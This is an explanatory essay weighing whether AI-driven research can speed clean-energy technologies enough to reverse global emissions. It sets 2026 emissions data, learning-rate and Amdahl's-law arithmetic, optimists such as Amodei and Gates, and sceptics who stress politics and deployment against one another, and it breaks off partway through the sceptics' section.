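# Could AI speed up clean-energy innovation and reverse emission trends? The case for and against technological optimism

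## How energy technologies cut emissions, and where emissions stand in 2026

Most of the carbon dioxide that people add to the atmosphere comes from burning coal, oil and gas for energy. Cutting those emissions means using less energy or replacing the machines that burn fossil fuels with machines that don't. Technological optimism is the view that new technology can make most of these cuts. Optimists increasingly base this view on artificial intelligence, which they expect to find better battery and solar materials, run power grids with less waste and speed up the design of power plants, all soon enough to turn global emissions downward. Their critics mostly agree that the technology will improve, but doubt that a shortage of inventions is the obstacle. They point instead to politics, finance, permits and slow construction.

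Both camps share some assumptions about how a technology leaves the laboratory and why it becomes cheaper as it does. They also argue from the same emissions record, which changed in an unusual way in 2026.

### From the laboratory to a quarter of new cars

An energy technology passes through roughly five stages: discovery, prototype, demonstration, factory production and mass adoption. The lithium-ion battery took about 45 years to go through them.

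The lithium-ion battery came out of several discoveries. In the 1970s the chemist Stanley Whittingham, working for the oil company Exxon, built a rechargeable cell in which lithium ions slid in and out of a layered material. Its other electrode was metallic lithium, which tended to grow whiskers that short-circuited the cell and could start a fire. In 1980 John Goodenough's group at Oxford found that lithium cobalt oxide made a much better positive electrode, giving about four volts compared with a little over two in Whittingham's cell.

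A prototype shows that the idea works as a device. Akira Yoshino, at the Japanese chemical company Asahi Kasei, built a prototype lithium-ion battery in 1985. He replaced the lithium metal used in earlier designs with a form of carbon that absorbs lithium ions, which removed the worst of the fire risk.

Demonstration is the stage where developers find out whether they can build a technology repeatedly, at realistic size and at a price somebody might pay. A battery needs a pilot production line, while a power station or steelworks needs a complete first plant, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take years to permit and build. Sony got lithium-ion cells through this stage and began selling them in 1991. Sales of camcorders, laptops and phones then funded nearly two decades of factory building before cells were cheap enough for cars, whose batteries store several thousand times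 as much energy as a phone's.

Mass adoption of electric cars is recent. One in four new cars sold worldwide in 2025 was electric, according to *Rhodium Climate Outlook 2026*, a set of projections from the research firm Rhodium Group (Mobir, Movalia and colleagues, 2026). Because cars stay on the road for fifteen years or more, the electric share of all cars in use, which determines how much oil they burn, is much lower.

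Improvements to an existing product can skip some of this. Existing factories can use a new electrode material, and nobody has to persuade drivers to buy a new kind of car. Even so, the lithium iron phosphate electrode, which Goodenough's later group in Texas published in 1997, took more than twenty years to reach about half of the world's electric-car batteries.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics and advises governments, wrote in *How will artificial intelligence transform energy innovation?* (2024) that identifying a new material by computer is less than half of the task, and that prototyping, commercialisation, mass manufacturing and market uptake can take years or decades. Energy analysts call the later stages deployment, meaning the building and use of a technology at scale.

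### Why things get cheaper as factories make more of them

Much of the fall in cost comes after the laboratory stage, while companies are already selling the product. Battery packs for electric cars now cost roughly a tenth of what they cost in 2010. Economists summarise such declines with a learning rate: the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles, where cumulative production means everything ever made and not just this year's output. Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, described the pattern for aeroplanes in the 1930s. In symbols:

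unit cost = initial cost × (cumulative production ÷ initial production)^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

The exponent b determines how steeply cost falls. The second line follows from the first because doubling production makes the ratio in brackets equal to 2, which multiplies cost by 2^(−b).

The IEA projects a learning rate of 15% for electric-vehicle batteries, so 2^(−b) is 0.85 and b is about 0.234. Suppose a pack costs $100 per kilowatt-hour once manufacturers have made a million packs. The cost falls to $85 at two million, about $72 at four million, and about $61 at eight million. Each further 15% cut takes twice as many additional packs as the last. Halving the cost takes a little over four doublings, or about nineteen times the original cumulative production.

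The formula ties cost to cumulative production rather than time. This matters for the argument over AI because costs fall more slowly when deployment slows. At a 15% learning rate, if cumulative production grows by 25% a year, it doubles about every three years and cost falls by about 5% a year. If growth slows to 10%, doubling takes more than seven years and cost falls by only about 2% a year.

In this formula, AI could raise b, so that each doubling of production cuts costs by more, or it could deliver a one-off cut through a better design or material. A design that takes 15% off the cost of a battery saves as much as one doubling of production. That saving matters more to a mature industry, whose next doubling may be a decade away, than to a young technology, which would have doubled its output soon anyway.

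Analysts disagree about how much AI could improve learning rates. The IEA reports that some see AI as a way to maintain current rates, since experts already question whether 15% can last for decades. As a caution, the agency cites Moore's Law, the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which has predicted progress poorly since around 2010. Other analysts think AI could raise learning rates far above today's.

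A learning rate is also only a line fitted to past prices. It does not prove that making more of something lowered its cost, because lower prices also increase sales, and research, factory size and raw material prices change at the same time. For example, the energy think tank Ember estimates that the average cost of battery storage fell 45% in 2025, according to Semafor's *Renewables had a record year* (2026). At a 15% learning rate, that drop would require nearly four doublings of cumulative production, or about a thirteenfold increase, in a single year. Storage grew fast in 2025 but far less than that, so something other than accumulated experience must have caused most of the drop.

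A buyer's choice finally depends on the green premium, the extra cost of a clean product over the polluting one it would replace. *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026), from the Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of energy companies, industrial firms and banks, estimates that clean electrification could cut around 60% of global emissions at little or no extra cost, mainly in power and road transport. The other 40%, from aviation, shipping, industrial heat and agriculture, needs solutions that still carry a green premium or face other hurdles. An AI system that found a cheaper way to make clean steel or jet fuel would help with this 40%. The 60% faces obstacles other than the green premium, and the Commission calls the transition as a whole a challenge of speed and delivery.

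### Four factors behind every tonne

To get from machines to emissions, energy economists use a simple identity, often named after the Japanese economist Yoichi Kaya:

CO2 emissions = population × output per person × energy per unit of output × carbon dioxide per unit of energy

The equation is true by definition, since the units cancel, but it is useful for checking that claims about emissions add up. For small changes, the yearly growth rates of the four factors roughly sum to the growth rate of emissions. For example, using realistic round numbers, if population grows 0.9% a year, output per person grows 2%, energy per unit of output falls 1.5%, and carbon per unit of energy falls 0.6%, then emissions rise by about 0.8% a year, close to their recent pace.

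On these figures, the first two factors push emissions up by 2.9% a year, and the last two pull them down by 2.1%. For emissions to fall by 4% a year, which would halve them in about seventeen years, the last two would together have to shrink by 6.9% a year, more than three times as fast as now. AI could affect three of the factors, sometimes in ways that raise emissions.

| Factor | How AI could lower emissions | How AI could raise emissions |
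|---|---|---|
| Population | Hardly at all | Hardly at all |
| Output per person | No likely route | Higher productivity, so that people make and buy more |
| Energy per unit of output | Less waste in buildings, factories and freight | Electricity for data centres; rebound effect |
| Carbon per unit of energy | Cheaper clean power and storage; better-run grids | Cheaper oil and gas; new gas plants for data centres |

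The rebound effect is the extra use of something because efficiency has made it cheaper. For example, if software cuts the cost of a delivery, people order more deliveries. Critics use the term "enabled emissions" for emissions from oil and gas that companies produce only because AI made production cheaper.

AI could also push emissions up by raising output per person. Many who expect AI to transform energy research also expect it to transform the whole economy. If AI added one percentage point to annual growth in output per person, energy intensity and carbon intensity together would have to fall one percentage point faster each year to offset it.

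### Three kinds of AI effect

The table groups AI's effects by the term of the equation they change. *Aligning artificial intelligence with climate change mitigation* (Lynn Kaack and colleagues, 2022) describes another common grouping, based on how directly the emissions result from the AI system.

Computing emissions come from making chips, constructing data centres, and generating the electricity used to train and run models. In principle, a company can measure these emissions.

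Application effects are the emissions that a particular use of AI directly avoids or causes. For example, a forecasting model avoids emissions when it lets a grid operator keep fewer gas plants idling in reserve, and a model that helps an oil company find a new field causes emissions. Measuring these effects requires a comparison with what would have happened without the AI. Nobody can observe that, so the estimate depends on the baseline the analyst picks.

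AI's system-level effects on emissions come through economic growth, prices, habits and the direction of innovation. Cheap automated driving might lead people to live farther from work, and a burst of discoveries in solar materials might draw investors away from gas. These effects could be by far the largest of the three, whether they raise or cut emissions, and they are the hardest to quantify. Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics is about this category, because reversing the global emissions trend would take changes in prices and investment well beyond the savings from individual uses of AI.

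### What happened to emissions in 2026

Emissions growth, the trend AI would have to reverse, has slowed. The Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that emissions from fossil fuels and cement will fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (GtCO2). The Global Carbon Project, an international network of scientists that publishes a yearly account of the world's carbon, released the figures on 10 November.

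Fossil emissions are set to fall in 2026, but total emissions are set to rise to 43.3 GtCO2, from 42.8 in 2025, because the total includes deforestation and other changes in land use. Drier conditions in south-east Asia, linked to El Niño, brought peat fires and forest damage. If land-use emissions had stayed at their 2025 level, the total would have fallen to about 42.6 GtCO2, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). AI for energy can do little about peat fires, so fossil emissions are the better test of the optimists' case, though warming depends on the total.

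The project's scientists decline, with good reason, to call the dip in fossil emissions a peak. The dip came mainly from oil, whose emissions fell 1.9% after the conflict in Iran closed the strait of Hormuz and pushed up prices. Emissions from gas fell 0.3%, while those from coal rose 0.6%. Glen Peters of the CICERO climate research centre in Norway, a member of the team, argues that a single year's drop counts as a peak only if structural change lies behind it. Ritchie and Rosado (2026) point out in *Global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are set to fall in 2026* that emissions have dipped briefly several times during their long rise since 1960, including sharply in 2020, and recovered each time.

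The projected dip in 2026 is also small compared with the uncertainty, as the projection ranges from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. Estimates differ even for 2025. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (2026), the project's full paper, estimates that fossil emissions grew 1.2%. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found growth of 0.7% for fossil fuels and industrial processes. *Global emissions almost flat as clean tech boom eats into fossil fuel demand* (Holder) reported that the IEA's count of energy-related emissions rose 0.4%. The three counts cover slightly different things, which explains some of the gap between them, but that gap of 0.8 percentage points is twice the projected fall in 2026.

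Solar, wind and electric vehicles now offset about two thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause, according to Carbon Brief. The project's release states that they meet two thirds of the growth in energy demand, but electric cars use energy rather than supply it, so the figure makes sense only for emissions. *《自然·气候变化》刊发研究显示：2026年全球二氧化碳排放量将暂时下降* (2026), on China National Radio's website, gives the underlying numbers from a study in the journal *Nature Climate Change*. Fossil emissions grew by 0.8% a year between 2019 and 2025. Between 2025 and 2028, economic growth and changes in energy use could add 2.59 GtCO2. On current trends, solar, wind and electric vehicles would offset 1.64 GtCO2 of that, or 64%. With faster deployment, they would offset about 2 GtCO2, roughly 80%.

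Even in the study's faster scenario, emissions rise by about 0.6 GtCO2 over three years. Corinne Le Quéré of the University of East Anglia, who led the study, nevertheless thinks a further acceleration could reverse the rise within a few years, and the gap is small enough to make that believable. More of three products that factories already make in enormous numbers would close it, without any new invention.

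Much else in the record supports optimism. Total CO2 emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. Fossil emissions were lower in 2025 than in 2019 in 59 economies that had grown over that period, according to a thread by the project's lead author, Friedlingstein (2026). Renewables supplied 99% of the growth in the world's electricity in 2025, according to the Energy Transitions Commission. Yet solar made only 8.7% of all electricity that year (Ember, cited in Axios' *Solar power drives a renewables inflection point*, 2026). Clean sources can supply nearly all the growth in electricity while most existing coal and gas plants keep running, and electricity is only part of energy use. India's fossil emissions are on course to rise 4.4% in 2026.

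The IEA is slightly more hopeful about the peak. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, raises the possibility that global CO2 emissions peaked in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's 4 December analysis, *'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* (Evans, 2026). The two positions are compatible, because only emissions after 2026 can settle whether 2025 was the peak. Even a peak would be a weak form of reversal, since emissions could then plateau for decades.

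### How much warming is on the way

Warming continues even when emissions plateau, because it depends on the total CO2 emitted over time. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), an annual update of climate statistics, estimates that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is increasing by 0.27°C a decade. At that pace, it will reach 1.5°C, the more ambitious limit in the Paris climate agreement, around 2030. The remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C, meaning the CO2 the world can still emit before passing that limit, is about 150 GtCO2, or three and a half years of emissions at 43.3 GtCO2 a year.

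The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded in October that temporarily exceeding the 1.5°C limit is now inevitable, according to Carbon Brief's *Opportunity has 'been lost' to meet 1.5C warming limit without 'overshoot'* (2026). A battery material discovered this winter cannot change that. If it took as long to develop as lithium-ion batteries did, it would reach mass adoption around 2070, and even a process several times faster would finish years after the 1.5°C budget is used up.

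It is still uncertain how far past 1.5°C the world will warm. The IEA's main scenarios differ in their assumptions about government policy. The current policies scenario counts only laws and measures already in force. The stated policies scenario adds plans that governments have firmly developed, but leaves out pledges with no firm policy behind them. The net-zero scenario works backwards from the goal of holding warming to 1.5°C in 2100. Evans writes that the world is on course for at least 2.4°C this century, and that the main scenarios barely changed from the previous year's despite the energy shock. The Energy Transitions Commission's estimate is similar, at about 2.5°C, and Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* reports that UNEP's latest estimate is 2.6°C under those plans.

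In the net-zero scenario, warming still reaches 1.7°C and stays above 1.5°C for decades before falling. Lowering the temperature requires removing CO2 from the air, and the technology for that does need much more development. By Friedlingstein's figures, carbon removal other than tree planting took out about 0.002 GtCO2 in 2025, equal to less than half an hour of that year's fossil emissions.

Every five years of emissions at the current level adds around 0.1°C to peak warming, according to Eco-Business's coverage of UNEP's report. By that estimate, if AI brought forward a lasting decline in emissions by five years, peak warming would be about 0.1°C lower.

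## The case that AI will speed up clean energy enough to matter

People who expect AI to turn emissions downward seldom write out their whole argument. Their essays and interviews, read together, rest on four premises:

1. Research ability limits clean technology. Cheaper batteries, reactors and fuels are physically possible, and the world lacks them mainly because too few skilled people have had time to look for them.
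2. AI multiplies research ability.
3. The technology that results costs less than the fossil fuel it replaces.
4. Buyers adopt the cheaper technology even in countries with weak climate policy.

If all four premises are true, emissions fall without any government forcing the change. A sceptic needs to refute only one. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give all four together only about a 41% chance. But the premises can hold for some products and fail for others. Cheap clean jet fuel would be worth having even if AI never helped with cement.

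### What the optimists claim

Several of the best-known optimists run companies that sell AI, and they tend to predict success without explaining how AI would achieve it. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* that triumphs such as "fixing the climate" would eventually become commonplace. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, is more specific. He hopes AI will help design new materials and perhaps a "perfect battery", according to *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026), a critical article in the socialist magazine Jacobin.

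Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein in September 2026 that the world will certainly use a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years' time. He still advised anyone who wants a sustainable future to "lean into AI", as Jacobin quotes him, because the world has never been better prepared to move to clean energy. He listed solar, nuclear fission, fusion and hydropower as candidates without picking one. Two years earlier he had made the simpler claim that the goal of AI is to get more done with much less energy, as Hiar reported in *Nvidia chief disputes climate consequences of AI* (2024). He now more openly accepts higher emissions for some years in exchange for better technology afterwards.

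Crusoe, a data-centre developer, also argues in Fortune (2025) that the potential savings from AI-derived technologies can greatly outweigh the extra emissions from data centres. The investor Andrew Beebe makes a similar case in Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026). He acknowledges that Google's emissions in 2024 were more than 50% higher than five years before, and that Crusoe is working with Google on a nearly gigawatt-scale gas plant in Texas. As an example of the benefits, he cites a 2024 Google trial on contrails, the heat-trapping ice clouds that form behind aircraft, which ran for 17 weeks on 2,400 transatlantic American Airlines flights. Reason's *AI isn't just extracting more fossil fuels—it's unlocking renewable energy too* (2026) describes a geothermal project in New Mexico that used AI to reduce its surface infrastructure.

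These effects are real, but they come from applying AI. Avoiding contrails does not lower the emissions count, because contrails are not carbon dioxide. The optimists' case for the larger change in prices that would reverse the global trend depends on their claim about research.

### Why research ability might be the bottleneck

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a careful account of that claim in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He admits that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about AI's benefits, and he spends much of the essay on what AI could not do quickly.

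Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies, each ten to a hundred times faster than a person. He asks how much such a system would speed up different kinds of work. More intelligence may do little for a project short of data or equipment, just as more pilots do little for an air force short of planes.

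Amodei lists five things that could hold AI back, and each applies to energy. The outside world runs at its own speed, and he names hardware and materials science as examples. Data can be missing. For example, there is little on how a new solar material ages over decades outdoors. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead, which limits wind power forecasts to a week or two. Laws, habits and governments also impose constraints. Amodei's own example is nuclear power, which works well technically but has had much less impact than it could because of regulation and misplaced fears. Physical laws are absolute, so an ordinary silicon solar cell cannot turn more than about 29% of sunlight into electricity. Amodei expects the other limits to be strict at first and then loosen, because intelligence can also be used to build better instruments, find quicker tests and help reform slow procedures.

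Within these limits, he guesses that AI could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times faster, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He points out that a small number of discoveries drive much of the field's progress and that the same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes. And since many discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could pursue them at the same time. He doubts AI could make a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

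Amodei makes this forecast for biology and neuroscience. He gives climate change one paragraph, where he expects AI-enhanced research to make cutting emissions far less costly and disruptive, removing many of the objections to it. Applying the tenfold figure to energy requires a separate argument.

Part of the pattern carries over to clean energy. John Goodenough's groups found two of the most important battery electrodes, which fits Amodei's point that the same people often make several major discoveries. In 1978, chemists first made the lead-based perovskite crystals that now look promising for solar cells, but nobody built a solar cell with them until 2009. An AI system that had read all the chemistry literature might well have made that connection sooner.

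The comparison between biomedicine and energy is weaker at the adoption stage. Amodei argues that biomedicine is unusual among technologies because doctors and patients generally use a drug once it exists. Energy lacks that advantage, at least for nuclear power.

### What AI's research record in 2026 adds

When Amodei wrote his essay, the idea that AI multiplies research ability was mostly a forecast, but it now has results to support it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disagree about where the method came from, but 88 hours is very fast whoever is right. An AI-assisted proof of the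 Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November.

AI is also speeding up the development of AI. It was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products by January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In November the independent evaluator METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's help with the research probably explains most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

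All this makes it much harder to argue that AI adds little to research. But mathematics and software are about the easiest fields for AI, because a computer can check the work. Software can verify the Navier–Stokes proof line by line, but to find out whether a new battery will last, somebody has to charge and discharge it until it wears out. At two hours per cycle, 3,000 cycles take 250 days, and testing a thousand cells at once doesn't make any of them age faster. Amodei guesses a factor of ten for biology, but METR estimates only a doubling in a field where most experiments run on computers.

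The year's result most relevant to energy is a new algorithm for linear programming, a method of finding the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of constraints. OpenAI released it in November, settling what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls one of the two big open problems in optimization. Grid operators use linear programming to decide which power stations run. But the new algorithm improves the guarantee for the worst case, and grid operators' software already handles ordinary cases well, so this major mathematical advance may do very little for the grid.

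How much AI's ability helps with batteries depends on how it saves time. Suppose a new cell takes ten years to develop, with four years of thinking and six year-long rounds of testing. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, development still takes 6.4 years. If AI also predicts results well enough to cut testing to two rounds, development takes 2.4 years. Most of the gain in this example comes from running fewer experiments. The optimists' case therefore depends on AI being good at predicting which materials will work, and evidence for that has to come from laboratories.

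### From better technology to cheaper technology

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, focuses mainly on cost. He founded Breakthrough Energy, an investment platform that has backed more than 150 clean-energy companies, and popularised the green premium, the extra cost of choosing a clean technology over a more polluting one. In *Three tough truths about climate*, Gates (2025) wrote that he was not sure in 2015 that the world would get the tools it needed, but that progress at Breakthrough's companies and elsewhere, together with the acceleration AI now provides, has made him confident. He expects new affordable zero-carbon technologies to be ready to roll out at scale within ten years, given the right investments and policies.

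His main evidence is that innovation has already changed the outlook. Ten years ago, he writes, the IEA expected the world to emit 50 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2040, and its forecast is now 30 billion. He attributes the drop to the green premium falling to zero or below for solar, wind, storage and electric vehicles. This is good evidence that cheap technology matters, but the IEA publishes several scenarios, so the size of the drop depends on which ones he compared. Actual emissions also kept rising over the decade. And government subsidies paid for much of the early production that made solar panels cheap, well before AI had much to do with it.

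The memo goes through five sectors of the economy, and its details show where AI research could help most.

| Sector and share of global emissions | Where a green premium remains | Where clean products already compete on cost, and what slows them |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, 30% | Clean steel, wherever clean electricity is not cheap enough | Clean cement from several companies; entering the world market takes years |
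| Electricity, 28% | Power available around the clock, such as new nuclear: well over 50% | Solar, wind and storage; the grid needs better transmission |
| Agriculture, 19% | Feed additives that stop cattle producing methane, which are nearly cheap enough | Zero-emission fertiliser; companies must make more of it and persuade farmers |
| Transport, 16% | Clean jet fuel: over 100% | Electric cars; charging is slow and chargers are scarce in some countries |
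| Buildings, 7% | No large premium in the memo | Heat pumps; too few skilled installers |

The middle column lists large research problems. Gates estimates that more than half of the emissions from electricity, or over 14% of the global total, could be eliminated only by round-the-clock sources. The right-hand column is mostly about factories, workers and customers. AI might help there too, but not through better chemistry.

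Costs also fall as cumulative production grows, and AI could speed that up by raising the learning rate. In the earlier battery example, three doublings at a 15% learning rate cut the cost of a pack by 39%, from $100 per kilowatt-hour to $61. If AI raised the rate to 20%, the same three doublings would cut the cost by 49%, to $51.

That gain is useful but fairly modest. If cumulative production grows by 25% a year, three doublings take a little over nine years. With the higher learning rate, the pack reaches $61 about two and a half years sooner, and its cost halves in about ten years instead of thirteen.

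A bolder assumption is that AI could help manufacturers learn ten times as much from every pack they make, while each doubling of experience still cut costs by 15%. The second million packs would then count as ten million, and the cost would drop to $57 after one doubling of production instead of $85. At eight million packs it would be about $37. After that, the pack would stay roughly 40% cheaper than it would have been without AI. Nobody knows whether a tenfold gain is realistic. Some of the historical decline in cost came from larger factories and cheaper raw materials, which learning more from each pack would not speed up.

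Ted Nordhaus, co-founder of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group unconnected with Gates's Breakthrough Energy, argues that AI could make clean technology cheaper even if it led to no discoveries. In *Could AI Save the Planet?* (2026), he says data centres' demand for electricity could itself speed up the deployment of clean power. He compares it with the growth in American electricity demand that brought on the nuclear building boom of the 1960s and 1970s, and with the expansion of grids in China and India, which drove the spread of solar, wind and batteries over the past fifteen years.

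### Cheap enough to sell without climate policy

Gates thinks the green premium has to reach zero. Middle-income countries produce 60% of emissions, he told McDonnell, a journalist at Semafor, and "they will not adopt high-premium stuff". He also thinks politicians cannot ask voters to pay more for green products. If he is right, a 10% premium on clean steel is nearly as bad as a 50% one, and research that removes the last 10% could open most of the world market at once.

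Amodei also expects some cheap energy technology to spread as mobile phones did in sub-Saharan Africa, where people wanted to buy them and no charity was needed. Solar panels are already spreading this way. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of them in 2024, largely because households and businesses wanted to escape expensive grid power.

Amodei also argues that people tend to adopt technologies they can choose for themselves, while those that get badly stuck, such as nuclear power, usually need a collective political decision. Rooftop panels, electric cars and heat pumps are mostly individual purchases. Reactors, long transmission lines and carbon pipelines need permits and public consent, so a lower price removes only one obstacle to building them.

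Further price cuts also strengthen the optimists' case because a clean technology can be cheap enough to win new customers but still too expensive to replace existing machines. Suppose electricity from a new coal plant would cost $70 per megawatt-hour, including $30 for fuel and running costs. Solar power with storage at $50 would undercut the new plant but not an old one, whose owner has already paid for construction and profits from running it at any price above $30. Solar with storage would have to fall below $30 to start closing existing coal plants.

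This would explain why most old plants kept running in 2025 despite the growth of renewables. It is also a good reason to want better technology even though solar is already cheap. Today's prices can slow the growth of emissions, but a lasting fall may need prices low enough to retire working power stations. In the example, going from $50 to $30 takes a little over three doublings of production at a 15% learning rate and about 2.3 at 20%.

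### A century in a decade, then robots

The most ambitious optimists think all of these calculations are too conservative because they are based on an economy that works much as it does now. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue in their 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. The number of human researchers grows by a few percent a year, while AI research effort can grow many times faster because it increases with the supply of chips, the efficiency of algorithms and the number of copies running. They reason that once AI's total effort rivals that of human scientists, research would move far faster than it has in the past.

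A century of progress in energy would mean having the technology of 2126 today. It's hard to say what that would include, just as someone in 1926 could not have foreseen solar cells, nuclear reactors or lithium-ion batteries. Progress on this scale would probably settle whether clean energy can be cheaper than fossil fuel, but the world would still have to build it.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who work at Forethought, the same research organisation as MacAskill, argue in *The industrial explosion* (2025) that AI capable of replacing human labour creates a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They describe three stages. In the first, AI tells human workers what to do and how to do it well, and Davidson and Hadshar think this alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the human workers. The third depends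 on nanotechnology, which builds things at the scale of atoms. The stock of physical labour might eventually double in days.

AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology doubles in efficiency perhaps every one to four years, and building a robot takes longer than copying a program. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect the industrial explosion to start after the explosion in AI research and to run more slowly.

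AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* is about how fast the economy could grow with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. The essay uses input–output tables, the government accounts of what every American industry buys from every other, to work out how quickly the economy could reproduce its own machines and buildings if labour were no longer scarce. It estimates that physical output would double roughly every year, compared with every few decades now. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a podcast on the same method, gives a doubling time of about a year even under heavy regulation.

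If solar output doubled every year, it would grow from 8.7% of the electricity supply in 2025 to match that year's entire supply in about three and a half years, leaving aside the storage and power lines needed to use it. On this view, construction is slow because labour is scarce, and sceptics are wrong to assume it will stay slow.

The same growth would also make emissions harder to control. If output doubles every year, carbon dioxide per unit of output has to halve every year just to keep emissions level, so robot factories would need to run on clean power almost from the start. But solar power limits how fast they could multiply, as a commenter on *The industrial explosion* pointed out about self-replicating factories that run on solar panels. Today's panels take about six to eighteen months, depending on the sunshine, to return the energy used to make them. An industrial system that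 ran only on such panels could hardly double much faster than that, and one that grew faster would burn gas.

Evidence about today's robots is less dramatic. Robot production doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, and output cannot rise much above that trend until companies build new factories. Most components are not in short supply, but a limited supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a motor move a joint accurately, caps production of humanoid robots at roughly 500,000 a year. That is about thirty times current output, and Epoch AI expects the cap to rise.

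Output that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade, while output that doubles every three years grows about tenfold. Ten times as many robots in 2036 might ease the shortage of heat-pump installers. Rebuilding the world's energy system in a few years would require the faster growth, which depends on AI first taking over nearly all human labour.

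## The case that politics and economics will decide regardless

A person can accept every AI result of 2026, the Navier–Stokes solution included, and still expect emissions to follow much the same path as they would without AI. That position rests on three premises:

1. Most of the emissions cuts needed this decade can come from technology that companies already sell.
2. Permits, finance, existing machines and organised opposition hold that technology back.
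3. AI does not remove these obstacles, or removes them too slowly to matter.

If all three claims are true, faster invention changes little in the years that determine how far warming overshoots 1.5°C. Proponents of this case disagree about much of the reasoning behind it, including whether a determined government could go any faster.

The first premise is strong for the near term. In *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change*, Dotson (2026) argues that the world already has the technology to solve climate change. Dotson, who models energy systems for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, blames the delay on fossil fuel interests and a lack of political will. Dotson adds that governments also have plenty of technical analyses, but changing policy takes coalitions and public support.

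The IEA partly agrees. Its 2021 roadmap to net zero concluded that all the technologies needed for deep emissions cuts by 2030 already existed. But it also estimated that nearly half of the cuts needed by 2050 would come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage, a share the IEA lowered to about 35% in 2023. So the claim that the necessary technologies already exist is roughly right for 2030 and wrong for 2050, and some of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics comes from having different dates in mind.

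### Why a faster laboratory may not help much

Suppose a new clean technology takes 20 years to get from the laboratory to the mass market, and discovery takes five of them. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, it takes six months and the total falls to 15.5 years. Even instant discovery would only reduce the total to 15 years. If the search began today, the tenfold speedup would bring the technology to the mass market in the middle of 2042 instead of the end of 2046.

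The table splits the other 15 years into two stages and tries some alternatives. The numbers are illustrative.

| What AI speeds up | Discovery (years) | Prototype and demonstration | Factories and mass adoption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Discovery, tenfold | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 15.5 |
| Discovery and prototypes, tenfold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 11 |
| Factories and adoption only, twofold | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
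| Discovery tenfold, the rest twofold | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 |

Doubling the speed of the last stage saves more time than making discovery ten times faster. Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a stage takes a share s of the total time and becomes k times faster, the whole process becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k) times faster. If s is a quarter and k is ten, the whole process becomes 1.29 times faster.

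This calculation measures how long one technology takes to arrive, but not how many arrive or how good they are. If AI finds ten promising electrodes a year where chemists used to find one, the later stages still take 15 years, but developers can pick the best of the ten, and a better product may sell faster. The gain is smaller for technologies that need expensive demonstration plants, such as steelmaking, because finding more candidates doesn't pay for more plants.

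In *AI in Research & Development*, an April talk for the San Francisco Fed, the economist Benjamin Jones (2026) said that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. He compares research to walking down a corridor of closed doors. Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew, but choosing which one to pursue is often only the start of the work.

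### Weak links in the whole economy

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, make the same argument about the economy. They treat output, Y, as a combination of many tasks:

Y = A × (∫ Xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0

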